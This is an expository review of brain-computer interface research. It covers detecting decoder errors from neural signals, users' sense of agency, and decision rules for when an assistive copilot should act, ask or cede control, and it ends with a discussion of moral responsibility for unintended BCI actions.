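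The researchers divided the recordings into 80-millisecond windows and labelled a window an error if the cursor moved away from the target. They then trained a naive Bayes classifier, which combines evidence from each neural feature as if the features were independent. For all four men, the classifier did better on data not used in training than a rule that always gave the more common answer. They tested it only on sets of trials in which at least 30% of the windows were errors, or 25% for the man with the best control. On days of good control, errors would be rarer and a larger share of the alarms would be false.

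They also asked whether the neural activity changed before the cursor went off course. They labelled the 200 milliseconds before each error as part of the error, even though the cursor was still approaching the target. A classifier trained on these labels detected errors sooner, with no significant change in accuracy.

Gontier and colleagues suggest that the men could tell the cursor was about to go off course. Their main evidence is that in three of the four men, neural activity just before an error resembled activity during the error. A simpler possible explanation is that when a man's attention slips, his neural activity may change before the cursor turns and stay changed while it strays. Some early change is also likely in any BCI, because neural activity drives the cursor. The decoder in this study smoothed its input over 440 milliseconds, so a bad command would appear in the recording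 before it had its full effect on the screen.

Which explanation is right matters a good deal for intent, though not for slowing down a cursor. If the men foresaw the error, the signal amounts to an objection from the user, but if their attention slipped, it indicates that the evidence about what they want has become unreliable.

Three of the men then used the detector in real time. Whenever it estimated the probability of an error at 85% or more, the software cut the cursor's speed to 30% of the decoded value. Gontier and colleagues slowed the cursor instead of stopping it so that the user could still see the effect of his commands and correct them. The men did sets of 40 trials, alternately with and without the detector.

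| Measure | C2 | P2 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials completed | Better | Better | No clear change |
| Targets reached per second | Better | Better | No clear change |
| Length of path | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Error in direction | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Distance from the ideal line | No clear change | Better | Better |
| Difficulty, as the user rated it | Easier | Easier | Easier |

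P4 already completed nearly every trial without help, so he had little to gain. C2 had the weakest control, and many of the electrodes contributed little.

A slower cursor is often easier to steer, so the detector might have helped just by slowing the cursor down. Gontier and colleagues think this unlikely, because the average speed often did not fall significantly and two of the men reached targets faster. A fairer test would slow the cursor as often as the detector did, but at random moments. The difficulty ratings are also open to doubt because, although nobody told the men that the decoder was changing, they could see that the cursor moved differently.

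The detector also worked on tasks it had not been trained on. When P2 used it to grab an object and drag it across the screen, he reached targets faster and found the task easier. When P4 used it in a video game where he had to hold a cup still under an ice dispenser, he finished sooner. Holding a device still is hard with many BCIs because noise in the recording keeps moving it, so slowing the device at the right moments should be especially useful for tasks like this.

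### Errors in decoded speech

When a speech BCI displays the wrong word, the user's neural response to the mistake may be detectable. Hou, Iacobacci and colleagues (*Error encoding in human speech motor cortex*, 2025) found such a response in the brain area that speech decoders already record from. A classifier used it to identify the decoder's errors with up to 86% accuracy. The neural patterns also varied with the type of mistake, such as whether the displayed word differed from the intended one in sound or in meaning.

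When the language model turns "I can't come on Friday" into "I can come on Friday", the user's response to seeing "can" could help reveal the error, because it is new evidence that doesn't depend on the context. The software could use that response to bring back the second-best sentence, or at least to keep the wrong one out of the decoder's training data.

The rarity of errors is a serious obstacle to detecting them word by word, because even a fairly accurate detector can flag far more correct words than incorrect ones. Suppose a detector is right 86% of the time for both correct and incorrect words, and the decoder gets 99.2% of words right, as Card and colleagues' decoder did with prompted sentences. In 1,000 words there would be 8 errors, and the detector would flag about 7 of them along with 139 correct words, so fewer than 5% of its alarms would be right.

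Checking whole sentences looks much more promising, because only 53.3% of the man's sentences at home were fully correct without editing. If a detector could judge sentences with the same 86% accuracy, about 84% of its alarms would be right. The software could then highlight a doubtful sentence before the synthetic voice read it out, and a false alarm would be only a minor inconvenience to the user. Nobody knows yet whether a single wrong word in a long sentence evokes a response strong enough to detect.

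### What the training labels call an error

The detectors in the cursor and finger studies learned from labels that depend on the same assumption as the labels for movement decoders. The experimenters chose the target, and the software treated any movement away from it as an error. Gontier and colleagues call the line from cursor to target the "motor intent" but acknowledge that it is a proxy.

The proxy can miss real errors and also flag movements that may not be errors. A cursor that spirals slowly inwards counts as well controlled the whole time, because its distance to the target keeps falling. If the cursor starts in the corner opposite the target, almost no movement counts as an error. In the finger study, Wallace and colleagues found that 64% of the "errors" for one finger group happened when the fingers were already inside the target. The fingers were drifting away from the target's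 centre, but the monkey only had to keep them within its edges, so it may not have minded.

A detector trained on crude labels can still work. If the classifier has learned to recognise the user's own sense that something is wrong, it should not flag an error when the user deliberately steers around a vase, even though the hand is moving away from the pill box. But it might flag one during the detour, while the user is concentrating on the vase, if it has learned to recognise weak or inconsistent signals instead. Gontier and colleagues found that neural activity carried less information about the target's direction during errors. This could be because the user was distracted or briefly aiming somewhere else, or because the recording was noisy.

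Researchers could test how the detector handles deliberate changes of course by counting its alarms when users are asked to take a detour or switch targets halfway. In the half-minute of data that Wallace and colleagues present in detail, two of the false alarms came just as the index finger's target changed. The neural activity may still have reflected the old target, in which case the detector would interfere when a user changes their mind.

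An error signal also indicates that something is wrong, but not what the user wanted. If the mug and the pill box are the only options, rejecting the mug is enough to select the pill box. If the man wants his glasses, which aren't on the copilot's list, rejecting the mug sends the arm to another wrong object.

Neural activity after an error may also carry some information about the correct choice. In an analysis of recorded data, Even-Chen and colleagues estimated which of four directions the correct square lay in after a monkey had selected the wrong one. They were right 68% of the time for one animal and 76% for the other, compared with 25% by chance. They note that the signal might come from the monkey already planning to move the cursor back, which would make it a new movement command rather than part of the error signal. Gontier and colleagues consider steering the cursor in the estimated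 correct direction a possible next step, but warn that a wrong estimate would make the error worse.

Some mismatches evoke no error signal. If the man has forgotten his first sleeping tablet and the arm brings him the pill box again, against the instruction he gave in the morning, he gets what he expects and wants at that moment, so he has no reason to respond as if something had gone wrong. A detector that relies on error signals can only compare the action with what the user has in mind at the time.

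### Whose action does it feel like?

Users can also judge for themselves whether the decoded intent matches their real intent. That judgment depends partly on the sense of agency, the feeling of having caused an action. If that feeling disappeared whenever a machine took over, people could reliably report when a copilot had replaced their intention with its own guess.

People's sense of agency responds to mismatches. Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, had people control a BCI and found that their sense of agency fell when the visual feedback was altered so that it no longer matched the decoder's output. Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021), in *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, had people learn to move a robotic hand by imagining movements, to test how the sense of agency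 depends on the degree of control, missing bodily sensations and fatigue. A 2026 review, *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism Linking Aging and the Sense of Agency*, concludes from scalp-based studies like these that controllability and feedback strongly influence the sense of agency.

But Evans and colleagues also found that altered feedback did not reduce the sense of agency in the same way when it corrected an action that the person had controlled poorly. People seem to judge their agency largely by whether the result looks right, and a copilot is designed to make results look right.

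An experiment without a BCI supports the same conclusion. In *Modified sensory feedback enhances the sense of agency during continuous body movements in virtual reality* (2021), participants traced a path with a hand they could not see, while a delay or a one-kilogram weight on the wrist disturbed their control. A ball represented the hand's position. In some trials, the software displayed the ball halfway between the hand's real position and where it should have been, which made their movements look more accurate than they were. Participants believed the ball matched their hand, and the altered feedback increased their sense of agency.

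People can even feel agency over actions they don't control. *Mine Works Better* (2021) reviews experiments in which researchers gave BCI users sham feedback, making the device respond as if they had succeeded when they had not. In one, participants controlled a robotic avatar that responded correctly 80% of the time, and rated their agency at 3.1 out of 7. When the researchers raised the rate to 90% by adding sham successes that did not come from the participants' neural signals, the rating rose to 4.6.

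So a user may sincerely claim as their own an action that the software produced, though this doesn't always happen. Some users of Javdani and colleagues' robot felt less in control even though its help made them faster. They used joysticks, so they could feel exactly what they were commanding and compare it with what the robot did. A paralysed person using a BCI often gets no such sensation from an attempted movement and has to rely more on sight.

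Implants let researchers separate what the user sees from what they feel. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (2025) describes a participant who attempted one of four hand movements on cue. A screen hid his hand and showed a virtual one, while a sleeve that stimulates the muscles moved his real hand, which he could still partly feel. The researchers made what he saw or what he felt match or conflict with the movement he attempted. The review of ageing and agency cites intracortical evidence that the motor cortex carries signals about such conflicts and about the feeling of agency.

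A device could in principle detect the user's feeling of agency without asking. But a classifier trained on that feeling would presumably make the same errors as the user. After a sham success, it would detect agency even though the software had done the work.

### Do users disown failures?

For *What is it like to use a BCI?*, Kögel, Jox and Friedrich (2020) interviewed nine people who had tried BCIs in medical research. The eight who had managed to operate one felt that they were the ones acting, partly because they believed that the device mostly did what they had in mind and that a machine is only a tool. One man, Walter (a pseudonym), said that about 95% of his commands worked. In the other 5%, he said, "there was another command, but still, it was me who was active".

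Users said "I did" or "it was me" when a command succeeded, but tended to say "there was a wrong command" when it failed. Kögel and colleagues suggest this may reflect an illusion of control, in which people take credit for successes and deny responsibility for failures. They also offer a more innocent explanation, that everyday language has no settled way to talk about BCIs.

Users differed in how readily they blamed themselves for failures. Walter got cross with himself after a wrong command because he assumed he had not concentrated. Wolfgang felt responsible because the computer "can't help it", though he also blamed noise from a building site and wondered whether the measurement had been poor. Neil and Nicole more readily blamed the equipment. Nicole said the technical team usually had to find a fault in the hardware or software, because her brain "was doing what it was supposed to do".

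Walter and Wolfgang had used scalp BCIs for three sessions each. Neil and Nicole had implants, dozens of sessions of experience, and engineers who could tell them what had broken. People may learn to place blame more accurately with experience, but four people are too few to show it. Kögel and colleagues asked for users' impressions and didn't compare them with system logs, so their study can't show who was right about any particular failure.

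In the interviews, Rudi said he was not allowed to get upset, because the emotion would change his signals and spoil the training. Robert found that if he worried about a wrong response, the next attempt went wrong too. The reaction that lets a device detect one mistake may therefore cause another. Users who train themselves not to react might control the device better but give an error detector less signal to detect.

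### Testing the user as a detector

These biases affect some questions more than others. Asking "Did you do that?" is a poor check on a copilot, since a user may say yes to anything that turned out well. Asking "Is that what you wanted?" is better, because the user only has to judge the result. But a man who is handed a mug may only then decide that he wants a drink, just as Maslen and Rainey's speaker might come to endorse an opinion that her device suggested.

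Vanacker and colleagues avoided this by asking their wheelchair drivers for their goal before the movement. A user who can't speak could look at the object first while an eye tracker records the choice. Asking before every reach would be too slow, but asking before a random sample of reaches would be enough to estimate how often the copilot goes to the wrong place. Stating a goal might make people stick to it, so the sample could understate how often they normally change their minds.

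Researchers could also measure how reliably users detect mismatches, as they would for a classifier. On some trials, with the participant's consent, they would make the copilot steer toward an object the user had not chosen. The share of these trials that the user reports as mismatches is the catch rate, and the share of normal trials reported as mismatches is the false-alarm rate. Sham-feedback experiments are similar, but in them researchers mostly ask participants how much control they felt, not whether the device went against their choice.

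Researchers have fewer chances to check for mismatches in daily life. The man in Card and colleagues' study can switch on a privacy mode that stops the system from recording, so the researchers don't know how the decoder performed in the conversations he kept private.

Combining error signals with self-reports gives less protection than it might seem, because both can depend on the user noticing the mistake. If the man looks away and misses that "can't" has become "can", he will mark the sentence as correct, and his brain will produce no error signal for the software to detect.

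## When should the system act, ask or hand control back?

Suppose the copilot estimates a 90% probability that the man wants his pill box. It can fetch the box, ask him first, or leave the steering to him. The right choice depends on both how likely a mistake is and how bad it would be.

### The price of a wrong guess

Let p be the probability that the system's best guess is right. If it acts without asking, the expected cost is the chance of being wrong, 1 − p, times the cost of a wrong action. If it asks, it uses up some of the user's time and effort. Assume for now that his answer settles the matter. The system should then act without asking when

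(1 − p) × cost of a wrong action < cost of asking

If a wrong action is 20 times as bad as asking, the system must be more than 95% sure before it acts. At 90% it should ask, because acting would be twice as bad on average. If the user can undo the action, and this makes a mistake only 4 times as bad as asking, anything over 75% is enough. The same copilot can therefore move a cursor with less confidence than it would need to pour hot tea.

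Some BCIs that flash options on a screen use a similar rule to decide when they have collected enough data. Ahmadi, Desain and Thielen (2024), in *A Bayesian dynamic stopping method for evoked response brain-computer interfacing*, derive the threshold from how bad it is to select the wrong option and how bad it is to miss the right one. With 36 equally likely letters, the odds against any one of them start at 35 to 1. If the two errors are equally bad, the evidence must favour a letter by 35 to 1 before the system selects it. If a wrong selection is ten times worse than a missed one, the evidence must favour it by 350 to 1. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that an emergency alarm needs the opposite setting, since the worst outcome is a missed call for help. In recordings from 12 people, giving wrong selections more weight relative to missed ones made the system slower and more accurate.

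These calculations assume that the user wants something. Much of the time the user is resting, and any action is wrong. *NeuroCommitSSM* (2026) therefore describes a robot arm that moves only if a separate "commit" decision, based on brain, muscle and eye-tracking signals, is positive. A system that checks once a second and wrongly starts an action on 1% of checks would do so about 36 times an hour.

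### When 95% sure is not 95% right

The rule only works if p is accurate. Suppose a decoder reports 96% confidence but is right in only 70% of such cases. The system acts without asking because it calculates an expected loss of 0.04 × 20, or 0.8, which is less than the loss of 1 from asking. The actual expected loss from acting is 0.3 × 20, or 6.

Real decoders can be further off than that. Kim and Parker Jones (2025), in *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics*, tested four decoders on scalp recordings of nine people imagining four kinds of movement. The decoders' average confidence was 61%, but they were right 33% of the time (guessing would give 25%). The worst was a Riemannian classifier, which compares patterns of shared activity across electrodes. Its average confidence was 73%, but it was right 30% of the time.

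Suurmeijer, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Motor Imagery BCI*, tested a similar classifier on the same public recordings and got a very different result. The classifier was right 58% of the time and slightly underconfident. The results probably differ because Suurmeijer and colleagues held back a fifth of each person's data for testing, while Kim and Parker Jones kept the sessions in order and tested on later ones. Kim and Parker Jones's Riemannian decoder had also scored 59% on its validation data before it dropped to 30%. A decoder can evidently look well calibrated in one test but become badly overconfident after its signals drift, so engineers need to recheck calibration on recent data.

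An overconfident decoder can still rank its guesses usefully by confidence. When Suurmeijer and colleagues discarded the least certain 70% of the classifier's outputs, its accuracy on the rest rose to over 80%. *Confidence-Aware Neural Decoding of Overt Speech from EEG* (2025) reports a similar gain for speech spoken aloud, from 70.9% over all trials to 87% on the most confident half. The system can use such a ranking to choose which guesses to ask about first, but deciding where to stop asking requires knowing how often the remaining guesses are right.

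Kim and Parker Jones also built a monitor that halts the robot when the evidence looks poor. It first mixes the decoder's probabilities with an even split between the four options, which at the strongest setting turns 90% confidence into 57.5%. It then checks for high uncertainty, muscle noise, a best guess that keeps changing, and a plan the robot can't carry out safely. They report that the monitor made the right decision in 94% to 97% of trials, halting when the decoder was wrong and proceeding when it was right. Decisions based on confidence alone were right in 71% to 78% of trials. However, the monitor halted the robot in 52% to 71% of trials, and all the results come from recorded data. The paper also reports a figure of 36.5% for clean signals in a separate noise test, which is hard to reconcile with the 94% to 97%.

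### Evidence that never settles the question

A system can wait for more neural data instead of asking. Whether waiting helps depends on which goals the decoder confuses. Kim, Ballyk and colleagues (2026) work this out mathematically in *Beyond Accuracy*.

In their model, the user has one of K goals, all equally likely at the start, and keeps it throughout. At each step the decoder may output a goal. A table called a confusion matrix gives the probability of each output for each true goal. The planner combines all the outputs so far using Bayes' rule and steers the robot toward the most likely goal, changing course if another becomes more likely, but never asks the user. The penalty at each step is the distance between the robot and the true goal.

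Regret measures how much worse the planner does than a robot that was told the goal at the start:

R(T) = sum over T steps of the expected value of (planner's cost − informed robot's cost)

Kim and colleagues prove that total regret stays below a fixed limit, however long the task lasts, if every goal has its own distribution of decoder outputs. If two goals have the same distribution, regret grows in proportion to time. The reason is that the chance of still favouring a wrong goal after t steps has an upper limit:

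P(wrong after t steps) ≤ (K − 1) × e^(−Γt)

Γ, the Chernoff information, measures how different the outputs are for the two goals that are hardest to tell apart. If Γ is above zero, the chance of error shrinks exponentially with more outputs, and the errors add up to a finite total. If Γ is zero, more outputs won't help because they carry no information about which of those two goals the user has.

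Suppose the man wants his pill box, mug, glasses or phone. Decoder A is always right when he wants the glasses or the phone, but when he wants the pill box or the mug, it outputs each of those two half the time. Decoder B is right 40% of the time whichever object he wants, and its errors are spread evenly over the other three.

| | Decoder A | Decoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 40% |
| Steps aimed at the wrong object, out of 600 | About 150 | At most 84 |
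| Steps aimed at the wrong object, out of 6,000 | About 1,500 | At most 84 |

The system should ask "pill box or mug?" straight away with decoder A, because waiting won't settle the question, but it can reasonably wait with decoder B. Judging the decoders by overall accuracy would lead to the opposite choices.

Kim and colleagues simulated five decoders that were all 50% accurate but differed in how badly they confused one pair of goals. Regret over 600 steps ranged from 22.7 to 162.6. They also used real scalp recordings to compare two decoders for the same person, each of which got 20 of 57 validation trials right (35.1%). From the two confusion matrices, they calculated limits of about 99 and 171 steps aimed at the wrong goal. When they then ran a simulated robot with each decoder's error pattern from a later session, regret was 11.3 for one and 108.8 for the other.

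The example is weaker evidence than it sounds. The two decoders were no longer equally accurate in the later session (48.3% and 34.7%), so comparing their accuracy on that session would also have identified the better one. The validation data contained only about 14 trials per goal, and Kim and colleagues present the pair as an illustration.

A larger test compared 417 pairs of decoders, matched for accuracy, using scalp recordings from 46 people. The measure identified the decoder with higher regret 56.2% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. It reached 77% when the decoders used different kinds of information, but those tests used photographs and recordings of arm and hand movement rather than brain signals. So far, then, the measure is little help in choosing between two decoders of the same scalp signal. The confusion matrix is still useful for spotting a pair of goals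 that the system should ask about.

### Changes of mind and repeated evidence

The proof assumes that the goal never changes. If it does change, a system that has counted more evidence for the old goal takes longer to switch. Suppose each output favours the true goal by 2 to 1, and the system has counted 50 outputs in favour of the pill box. If the man now decides he wants the mug, it will take another 50 outputs just to bring the odds back to even.

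Engineers can make the software give less weight to old evidence. If it shrinks the logarithm of the odds by a fifth before adding each new output, the odds in this example level off at 32 to 1, or 97%, and four contrary outputs are enough to reverse them. But the system's confidence can then never exceed 97%, and with real, noisy outputs it will occasionally favour the wrong goal no matter how long it runs. Regret would keep growing, though perhaps slowly. A designer has to choose between near-certainty about a fixed goal and a quick response to a new one.

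The proof also assumes that each output is independent evidence. In the simulation, the planner received a new independent output every 0.05 seconds. A decoder that needs about a second of recording for each output, as UCLA's does, could supply perhaps one independent output a second. Decoder B's 84 wrong steps would then last well over a minute instead of about four seconds.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that neural signals are correlated over time, and say that this makes their limits conservative. That seems right for the minimum number of errors they derive. But correlation makes their maximum less conservative, because a formula that counts the same evidence several times predicts that errors will die out too soon.

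### When the goal is missing from the list

The planner's list of possible goals must also include the right one. Otherwise the planner can assign a wrong goal a probability close to 1, as the copilot did with the pill box when the man wanted his glasses.

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, avoid this by asking how well each goal explains the user's behaviour, without dividing 100% among the goals. For each one, the software compares the user's route so far, plus the best way to finish it, with the best route from the start. Leaving out a small constant, the formula is

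confidence = n ÷ (2 × extra cost)

where n is the number of time steps times the number of directions of control, and the extra cost is how much worse the user's route is than the best one. The user's share of control is 1 divided by the confidence in the likeliest goal, up to a maximum of 100%. If n is 30 and the extra cost is 3, confidence is 5 and the user has 20% of the control. If the extra cost is 30, confidence falls to 0.5 and the user has all of it.

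In a demonstration where the user's goal was not on the system's list, a method based on Bayes' rule quickly assigned high confidence to a wrong goal and took over, while situational confidence left the user in charge. Eleven people then steered a simulated arm with a keyboard. When their goal was on the list, situational confidence worked as well as ordinary blending. When it wasn't, users made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys than with blending, and did about as well as with no assistance. The system could also learn a new task from five demonstrations and then assist with it.

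This would not fully solve the problem of the glasses, which are just behind the pill box. A man reaching for them takes a nearly perfect route to the pill box until the hand passes it. Until then, nothing in the movement shows that the software's prediction is wrong, so the software may close the hand on the box before it goes any further.

Noise is a bigger problem for BCIs. Zurek and colleagues warn that a very noisy operator with a familiar goal can look like one with a new goal. The system would then hand control back when the user's signals are at their worst. UCLA's paralysed participant never succeeded with the robotic arm unaided, so he would have failed if given full control. Pausing to ask would be a better fallback for such a user. He or she might also struggle to give five demonstrations.

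Another approach builds the list from the objects on the table. In *GUIDER*, Kenny, Contreras and colleagues (2026) call this "goal-free" inference, meaning that nobody specifies the objects in advance. The software takes a colour and depth image, removes points close to the table surface, picks out regions that stand out, and keeps those that the robot's two-finger gripper could grasp. As the arm moves, the software updates the probability that each region is the intended target.

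Kenny and colleagues tested this on recordings of a person using a joystick to make tea, fetch medicine and pack belongings. In all 20 steps, the true target was among the candidates. On average, the system settled on it after 3.7 seconds, 49.6 seconds before the operator first tried to grasp it. From then on, its top guess was right 96.4% of the time. That figure fell to 67.4% in the hardest case, a small tea bag among similar ones.

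The 3.7 seconds is how long the guess took to become correct and stay correct, which the researchers could work out only because they knew the target. A system in use would need a confidence threshold to decide when to act, and might wait longer or act on an earlier, wrong guess. Building the candidate list also took nearly five seconds each time. The study had one operator, and the software made predictions without moving the arm, so the study doesn't show whether acting on the predictions would have helped.

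A list of graspable regions also leaves out some things a person might want to do, such as pushing the mug aside or pointing at it. Making the list longer adds pairs that could be confused, from 6 pairs with 4 objects to 45 with 10. Kim and colleagues showed that a single indistinguishable pair is enough to make regret grow without limit.

### Showing the guess before acting

If the user can see what the system has inferred, he can object before it does anything irreversible. The robot's movement can show him what that inference is. When the mug and the pill box are close together, the shortest paths to them look much the same at first. A legible movement leans towards one side early, so an onlooker can tell which object the robot is heading for.

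Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, have the robot choose the movement m with the highest score:

score = λ × log[P(m | inferred goal) ÷ P(m | closest rival)] − distance left to the inferred goal

P is the probability that a user with that goal would make the movement, and λ sets how much weight clarity gets relative to progress. At λ = 0 the robot takes the direct route.

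Twenty people used a game controller to steer a dot towards one of two neighbouring targets, and the software paused each trial halfway to question them. With ordinary assistance, they said the robot had understood them in 38% of trials, compared with 96% with medium legibility and 99% with high legibility. They could name the target the robot had inferred in 54% of trials with ordinary assistance, little better than the 50% expected from guessing, and again in 96% and 99% with medium and high legibility.

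Fifteen people then steered a real robot arm towards one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible motion reduced their control effort by 27% but increased the time per trial by 12%, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. That is worthwhile for someone who finds steering tiring. In the simulation, though, some participants found the most legible setting too assertive.

Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident but wrong. They note that legible motion could make such a mistake more obvious but also harder to override, because the robot takes more control as its confidence rises. Their robot also took full control whenever a participant let go of the stick. A BCI has no stick to release, and its decoder can produce commands from noise. A weak signal may mean that the user agrees, is tired or has fallen asleep.

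A screen can show the guess without moving the arm. In *NOIR 2.0* (2025), a robot system controlled by scalp signals, the user confirms or rejects each decoded choice by tensing a muscle, such as by clenching the jaw, so the answer doesn't pass through the decoder that made the guess. The system can also learn to predict the object and the action, which let users skip selecting them 83% of the time. Even so, the average time users had to spend on a task fell by only 12%, from 4.76 to 4.18 minutes.

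For speech, *Brain-to-Language Decoding* notes that a confirmation step can prevent an unwanted utterance but takes time and can interrupt the conversation. With a cancel window, the system announces its guess, waits a few seconds and goes ahead unless the user objects. If nine out of ten guesses are right, the user has to respond to one action in ten instead of every one.

If the system misses a cancellation, the arm does what the user was trying to stop, whereas nothing happens if it misses a confirmation. Cancel windows therefore suit actions that are easy to reverse, such as opening a document, while pouring hot tea or sending a message should wait for a "yes". The window also has to be long enough for the user, since someone who needs ten seconds to produce a signal can't use a three-second window.

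### When every answer is slow and may be misread

A user without reliable muscle control has to confirm, cancel and undo through the BCI itself. Ma, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *BCI-Utility Metric for Asynchronous P300 Brain-Computer Interface Systems*, set out what this costs in typing. Let c be the time for one selection, p the probability that it is right, and T the average time to get a correct letter, including repairs. After a mistake, the user must delete the wrong letter and select the right one. Each of these takes T on average, because the deletion can go wrong too. So

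T = c + (1 − p) × 2T, which gives T = c ÷ (2p − 1)

| Accuracy of each selection | Selections per correct letter, on average |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.1 |
| 90% | 1.25 |
| 75% | 2 |
| 60% | 5 |
| 55% | 10 |
| 50% or less | No finite average |

Recovering from a mistake therefore takes 2T selections, which is 4 at 75% accuracy and 10 at 60%. The usefulness of an undo button depends on the decoder's accuracy, and at 50% the button is useless because corrections create errors as fast as they remove them.

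Some users are close to that point. *SSVEP BCI and Eye Tracking Use by Individuals With Late-Stage ALS* reports on two people who typed by attending to flickering options. On average, correct letters made up 45% of one person's selections and 63% of the other's. The rest were mistakes and backspaces.

When accuracy is this low, a system that skips uncertain trials can make far fewer mistakes without keeping the user waiting much longer. Ma and colleagues extend their formula to systems that skip a trial when the evidence is weak. By that formula, Suurmeijer and colleagues' classifier needs about six trials per correct result if it acts every time at 58% accuracy, and it makes two or three wrong selections along the way. If it skips 70% of trials and is right in 80% of the others, it needs about five and a half trials per correct result and makes only one wrong selection for every three correct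 results.

Confirmation can also work when the answers are imperfect. *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022) describes a man with ALS who had lost all reliable muscle control, even of his eyes. He answered "yes" or "no" by raising or lowering the firing rate of neurons near his electrodes, and he heard that rate as the pitch of a tone. In practice trials, 86.6% of his responses were correct.

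Suppose a system's guess has an 80% chance of being right, and it asks a user whose answers are this reliable. A "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.866 ÷ 0.134, or about 6.5, which raises the probability to 96%, just above the 95% threshold. A "no" lowers the probability from 80% to 38%. The guess may well still be right, so the system should ask again or offer an alternative instead of ruling it out. If the guess starts at 70%, one "yes" raises it to only 94%, so the system would need a second.

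The longer a question takes to answer, the greater the burden of asking. If that burden is 5 instead of 1, and the harm from a wrong action is still 20, the system should act once it is 75% sure instead of 95%. By this arithmetic, it should act without asking most often for the people who find it hardest to answer. That may be right for choosing a television channel, and many of them might prefer it to constant questions. But people who answer slowly also take longer to stop or repair a mistake, so the harm from a wrong action is often greater too. If both the burden and the harm are five times higher, the threshold goes back to 95%. Designers who adjust only for the burden of asking will make the system act too soon for these users.

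Chaudhary and colleagues also applied a threshold to whole days. They usually let the man start spelling only after he had got about 80% of that day's practice trials right. On 28 of 135 days he fell short, so they did not attempt spelling. This avoided sessions that would probably have produced nonsense, but it left him unable to spell out a complaint or request on those days.

On days when he produced intelligible text, he averaged about one character a minute. At that speed, deleting a 20-letter phrase one letter at a time could take 20 minutes. He used some of his spelling time to ask for a way to "save edit and delete whole phrases". A single command that deletes a phrase makes mistakes much quicker to fix, even if the decoder doesn't improve, so a system with that command doesn't need to ask him as often.

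## Who is morally responsible when the device does something the user did not intend?

Suppose the man wants his pill box, but the copilot's prior gives the mug a higher probability. The arm lifts the mug and spills hot tea on a visitor's hand. The man did not intend to hurt her, or even to touch the mug.

People usually judge moral responsibility for a harm by how much control a person had over its cause, whether the person could have foreseen it, and what the person intended. In *When Thinking is Doing*, Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu compare two men who each punch someone during an argument and then claim that they didn't mean to. Sam used his own arm. Few would believe him unless he had a muscle spasm, because people normally control their arms very well. Bob used a robotic arm that moves when he vividly imagines a movement. He may have decided to throw the punch, but he may also have imagined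 it involuntarily, or the decoder may have mistaken some other neural activity for a command.

A copilot reduces both the user's control over the device and their ability to foresee what it will do. Rainey and colleagues distinguish executive control, which sets a goal such as "get the cup", from implementational control, which carries the goal out. Every BCI takes over some of the implementation, because the user has no say in how the decoder processes the signal. If a "smart" arm also infers the goal, the user loses some executive control. A user who doesn't know how the software will interpret a signal can't reliably predict the result.

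Rainey and colleagues also argue that no amount of practice could give a user complete control. Someone can intend to make coffee the whole time he reads a newspaper, then get up and make it. Nothing obvious marks when the plan becomes an action, so engineers don't know what should trigger a decoder. But a decoder needs only a reliable difference in the signal, not a full theory of intention. Kunz and colleagues later found such a difference between attempted and inner speech, though not between planning to act and acting.

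Poor control seems to make the user less responsible for what the arm does, but if he knows his control is poor, using the arm near other people may be reckless. Rainey and colleagues compare such a user to an untrained driver, who has some excuse for choosing the wrong gear but none for driving in the first place.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for machines that learn, and ethicists have since applied it to BCIs. Wolkenstein, Jox and Friedrich (2018), in *Brain–Computer Interfaces*, trace the possible gap to shared control, which makes it hard to tell whether an action came from the person or the machine. *Mind the accountability gap* (Practical Ethics, 2016) extends the worry to other medical devices, including insulin pumps and implanted defibrillators.

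For the spilled tea, the argument can be set out like this:

1. People are morally responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could reasonably have foreseen it.
2. The man did not control the choice of the mug and could not reasonably have foreseen it.
3. The engineers and clinicians were not controlling the arm at the time and could not have foreseen this movement.
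4. Software cannot be morally responsible for anything.
5. There is nobody else who might be responsible.
6. Therefore, nobody is morally responsible for the scald.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Some researchers hope to build moral reasoning into machines and might dispute the claim about software. But even if they succeeded, blaming the copilot would do little for the visitor. Most of the disagreement is about how much control and foresight a person needs to be responsible, and whether it is enough to have had them earlier.

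The claim about the engineers looks weak once many people use the same system. Suppose the system misreads one intention in 100,000 and acts on 1,000 a day from each user. Each user will experience a misreading every 100 days on average, without being able to predict when. A company with 10,000 users can expect 100 misreadings every day. It can't foresee this particular visitor's injury, but it can foresee that some people will get hurt, and it can reduce the number in advance, for instance by requiring the user to confirm before the arm lifts a hot drink. The company may still be blameless if it took every reasonable precaution.

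Somebody may also be responsible without anyone being able to find out who. LMU Munich's summary of a paper by Christoph Bublitz and others calls this an epistemic gap, because it can remain unclear whether the person or the BCI started a movement. A log that stored the user's decoded command separately from the copilot's would narrow the gap by showing which of them favoured the mug, but it would not show whether the user's command came from a decision or a stray thought.

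### Does it matter whether the user needs the device?

Rainey and colleagues think people should mostly treat BCI actions like any other actions, perhaps as a complicated kind of tool use. If producing neural activity didn't count as acting, they argue, nobody could do wrong with a BCI, however carelessly they used it. They find this absurd and illustrate why with two wheelchair users. Nina has a severe physical disability and relies on a BCI wheelchair every day, while Rick can walk and uses one for fun. If Rick runs into a bystander, he seems reckless, since he had no need to take the risk.

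Rainey and colleagues think Nina's responsibility depends on how her accident happened. They consider her blameless if she saw the bystander but couldn't correct her course in time, or if the BCI malfunctioned. If steering took so much of her attention that she didn't notice the bystander, she may be responsible, and they would consider giving her more training. If she failed to allow for the risk of a collision, they hold her responsible and suggest software that automatically steers away from people.

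The verdict on a malfunction is incomplete because it leaves out what Nina knew. If the chair had been veering left all morning and she drove it into a crowd anyway, the malfunction would not fully excuse her. Automatic steering also affects her moral responsibility. It may prevent collisions, but it gives software more of the driving, so she has less control over any that still occur.

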